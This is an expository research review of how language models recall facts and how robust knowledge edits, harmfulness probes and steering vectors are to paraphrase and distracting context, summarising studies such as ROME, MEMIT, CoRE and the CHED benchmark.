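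A model can complete a factual prompt correctly without knowing the fact. It might guess that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden, for example. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated such cases in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They built four sets of prompts for each model:

- exact recall, where the model gives a correct and confident answer about a well-known subject and shows no sign of using a shortcut
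- heuristics, where the model gives a confident answer about an invented person, which it can't have memorised
- guesswork, where the answer is of the right type but changes with the wording
- ordinary text, where the next word isn't a fact at all

The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised a fact.

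Causal tracing showed a clear peak in the middle MLPs at the last subject token only when the model relied on exact recall. When it relied on heuristics, no position was decisive. When it guessed or processed ordinary text, the late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most.

Saynova and colleagues then traced a mixture of 330 recalled facts, 340 heuristic answers and 330 guesses. The average effect again peaked at the last subject token, although 67% of the prompts came from sets that lacked this peak on their own. For example, if restoring a state recovered 45% of the lost probability for a third of the prompts and nothing for the rest, the average would be 15%, which would still stand out if every other position were near zero.

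The original experiments may well have used such a mixture. GPT-2 XL correctly completes 1,209 facts from Meng and colleagues' dataset. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of these were likely to involve heuristics. They also found 365 that the model probably hadn't memorised, because the subjects were so obscure. They don't treat these counts as proof that heuristics shaped the earlier results.

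Blocking attention in GPT-2 XL gave similar results. When the final position could not attend to the name in some layers, the answer's probability fell by up to 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. It hardly fell for heuristics. This makes sense if the model always favours London after "was born in", but a guess based on a Swedish-sounding name must use information from the name. The set of heuristic prompts includes both kinds of shortcut, so its average may hide differences between them.

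The differences were consistent enough that a small neural network, given only the tracing effects at three token positions, identified the right set for 72 to 78% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

However, this study provides little evidence about what happens when the subject moves. Every factual template starts with the subject, so the state at the end of the name is identical in all wordings of a question. Consistent answers across those wordings show that later processing is robust, but not that the state at the name is.

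### How much the state at the name changes

In *See the Unseen*, Huang, Lei and colleagues (2024) compared states at the last subject token across paraphrases that change the text before the name. For instance, one paraphrase of a prompt about the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language begins with an unrelated sentence about two other people. Apart from the name, the original prompts and the paraphrases shared few words.

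One experiment measured how MLP activations at a name's last token changed when the prompt was paraphrased, subtracting the values for the original prompt from those for the paraphrase at one layer of GPT-2 XL and one of GPT-J. The control was the same comparison at an opening bracket inserted before each name. If a name's last token is unusually stable, its activations should change less, or at least less erratically, than those at the bracket.

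Most of the differences at the last subject token were close to zero and spread fairly evenly in both directions. In GPT-2 XL, the differences at the bracket were much more lopsided, with a skewness of −5.12 compared with −0.53 at the name (a symmetrical distribution has a skewness of zero). In GPT-J, the two positions differed much less, with a skewness of 0.45 at the bracket and −0.20 at the name.

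These figures describe the shape of the changes rather than their size. Most activations in these models are also close to zero to begin with, so we would expect small differences for most neurons. It is more useful to compare the variation between wordings with the variation between subjects. In Liu, Si and colleagues' measurements of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keys varied far less between wordings of the same fact than between subjects. The state at the end of a name therefore seems to change with the earlier text but remain recognisable.

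Even these modest changes matter for editing. Huang and colleagues added random noise to the MLP activations while they searched for the new value, to imitate wordings the edit hadn't been fitted to. On a set of factual questions, this raised ROME's accuracy on paraphrases from 87.9% to 92.0% for single edits. MEMIT's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 72.2% for single edits and from 74.8% to 84.3% for batches of 100.

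### Edits after a distracting sentence

The KEBench tests showed that edits keyed to the last subject token survive paraphrasing better than edits keyed to the end of a question. But an edited model often has to use its new fact mid-conversation, and earlier sentences may cause it to revert to the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called CHED to test this.

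Each test puts one sentence before the prompt. Suppose an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. The sentence might name the old answer, basketball, or contain a word linked to it, such as FIBA, the international basketball federation. Park and colleagues took the linked words from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and favoured rare words close in meaning to the answer. GPT-4o mini then wrote sentences of up to 20 words containing them. The benchmark has more than 314,000 sentences with linked words, for 21,782 facts.

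An edit counted as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens included the new answer and not the old one. The table shows success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. CoRE, the paper's own method, builds on MEMIT.

| Sentence before the prompt | No edit | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Word linked to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
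| Word linked to the old answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Names the old answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Word linked to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |
| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

MEMIT's success rate fell by 18 points after a sentence with a word linked to the old answer, and by almost half after a sentence that named the old answer. The content of the sentence matters more than its presence. In a separate test that checked only the next ten tokens, MEMIT succeeded 92.4% of the time after a random sentence and 86.5% after one with a linked word. When the sentence came from the user, these figures were 87.4% and 73.9%. The linked word alone lowered the success rate about as much as a whole sentence.

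MEMIT already averages its keys over several short openings, but these begin with common words such as "The" or "Because", which have little to do with the fact. CoRE uses openings made from the subject, the old answer and the new answer instead. It also adds a penalty to the search for the new value:

penalty = λ/(LD) · Σ_l Σ_(i<j) ‖h_i(l) − h_j(l)‖²

Here h_i(l) is the hidden state at layer l with opening i, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each hidden state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the same edit produces different states after different openings.

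CoRE cut the loss caused by linked words from 18.2 to 9.3 points, but it cut the loss caused by naming the old answer only from 44.5 to 37.0. Most of the improvement with linked words came from the new openings, which raised MEMIT's success rate from 72.7% to 80.1% without the penalty. Another method, EMMET, still succeeded 78.0% of the time when the sentence named the old answer, but its edits nearly destroyed the model's general abilities.

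A distracting sentence might undo an edit by changing the state at the end of the name, so that the prompt triggers less of the edit, or by suggesting the old answer to the model directly. Earlier text can suggest an answer without any edit, since naming the false new answer was enough to make the unedited model produce it 40.1% of the time. The final token also attended to the linked words more than chance would predict. Neither result rules out a change in the name's state. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep the sentence but restore the state that the name's last token has without it. If the edit then worked, the changed state would be the problem.

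### Synonyms for the subject

Changing the name itself is a different test, because the token that supplied the key may no longer appear. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist", but the edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for the medical term "odontalgia". An edit keyed to a particular name can be expected to work for a synonym only if the model represents the two similarly at the edited layer.

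ROME also did much worse when the answer had to take another form. After an edit that changed Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also complete "Anaxagoras is a" with "linguist". The key is the same for this prompt, so token position doesn't explain the drop. One likely cause is that ROME penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "[subject] is a", which directly discourages the new completion.

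### Position and paraphrases in a diffusion model

Masked diffusion models lack a causal mask, so words after a name can change the state at its last token. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* shows that this happens in the first attention layer of LLaDA-8B. That layer kept 84% of its effect on the answer when the name's tokens could attend only to the words for the relation, but 21% when they could attend only to one another. Rewording the relation therefore changes the state at the name's last token even when the name comes first.

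Every token of a name can attend to the relation in such a model, so the last one has no structural advantage. To see whether it was still the best place to edit, the researchers tried keys from the first token, the last token and the average over the whole name. They chose a position using 4,694 edits and then checked it on 1,000 others. These are the success rates on paraphrases:

| Source of the key | First set of edits | Held-out edits |
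|---|---|---|
| First token of the name | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| Average over the name | 73.6% | 75.4% |
| Last token of the name | 84.6% | 82.1% |

With the original wording, all three choices succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the choice of token mattered mainly for paraphrases. The last token's lead over the first shrank from about 17 points to 14.5 on the held-out edits. The paper attributes this partly to having chosen the position on the first set. But there were only three options, and the last token was 11 points ahead of the next best, so selecting it on that set should have inflated its lead very little. With 1,000 edits, a drop this size could easily be chance.

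The held-out set contains different edits with the same type of wording. The result shows that the last token's advantage carries over to other facts, but not that it would hold for every kind of paraphrase.

Other measurements help explain why paraphrases are harder. In LLaDA, a paraphrase triggered about 61% of an edit on average, compared with 3% for a prompt about another subject. The paper's method fits each new value to many versions of the statement, including some with parts of the relation masked. This more than doubled the edit's effect on answers to paraphrases, even though the paraphrases still triggered about the same share of the edit. The improvement therefore came mainly from a better value rather than a closer match between keys.

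### Probes and shared vocabulary

A probe can fail on new wording because it has learned to recognise particular words. Maruyama and Pace tested this with probes for harmfulness at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Each probe was the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. They made separate probes for seven types of harm, such as violence and privacy violations.

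On new prompts from the same sources, the probes scored very well even when the model had random weights and couldn't have understood the text. Maruyama and Pace therefore had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. Early in training, AUROC on the rewritten prompts fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some types of harm. After chat training it remained high, which suggests the finished model represents something more general than the words in the probe's training data.

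The rewriting didn't remove every shortcut. Probes for violence and privacy violations scored almost perfectly with random weights even on the reworded prompts. The instructions for rewriting harmful prompts specified the same average length and punctuation as the probes' training prompts, so those cues could have remained.

Paraphrasing can even give probes a shortcut. Maruyama and Pace also used test sets that Wang and colleagues built for a 2025 study of how such probes generalise. In one, the harmless prompts were copies of harmful ones with only the dangerous content replaced, and the untrained model scored close to chance. In another, the harmless prompts had also been paraphrased, and scores early in training rose again. The paraphrasing had given them a different sentence structure from the harmful prompts, which a probe could detect, so a fair test has to reword both groups in the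 same way.

These results are more about harmfulness probes in general than about the choice of token. Maruyama and Pace explain how they chose the layer but don't specify the token position. Repeating the test with one probe at the end of the instruction, one at the end of the chat template and one averaged over all tokens would show whether some positions depend less on vocabulary than others.

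### Steering after a change of wording

Maruyama and Pace also used their directions as steering vectors on the finished chat model. Directions from the earliest stages of training, which had separated the original prompts well, either made the model incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from later in pretraining had modest effects, and those from after chat training worked much better. Separating prompts by their vocabulary is evidently a poor way to find directions that change the model's behaviour.

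They didn't compare steering on original and reworded requests, so they didn't test whether a steering vector still works when a request is paraphrased. Braun came closer by comparing vectors from seven types of prompt, but varied only the prompts used to make the vectors, not the wording of the requests being steered.

In steering, the researcher adds the vector whatever the hidden state is, so it doesn't depend on a matching key as a ROME edit does. Its effect can still vary with the wording, since the same vector may change the outcome for one hidden state but not another. A direct test would add the same vector at the token with the same role in several paraphrases of each request, and measure how often the model's behaviour changes. Including paraphrases with the important words near the beginning and near the end would also show whether the best position to steer moves with them.
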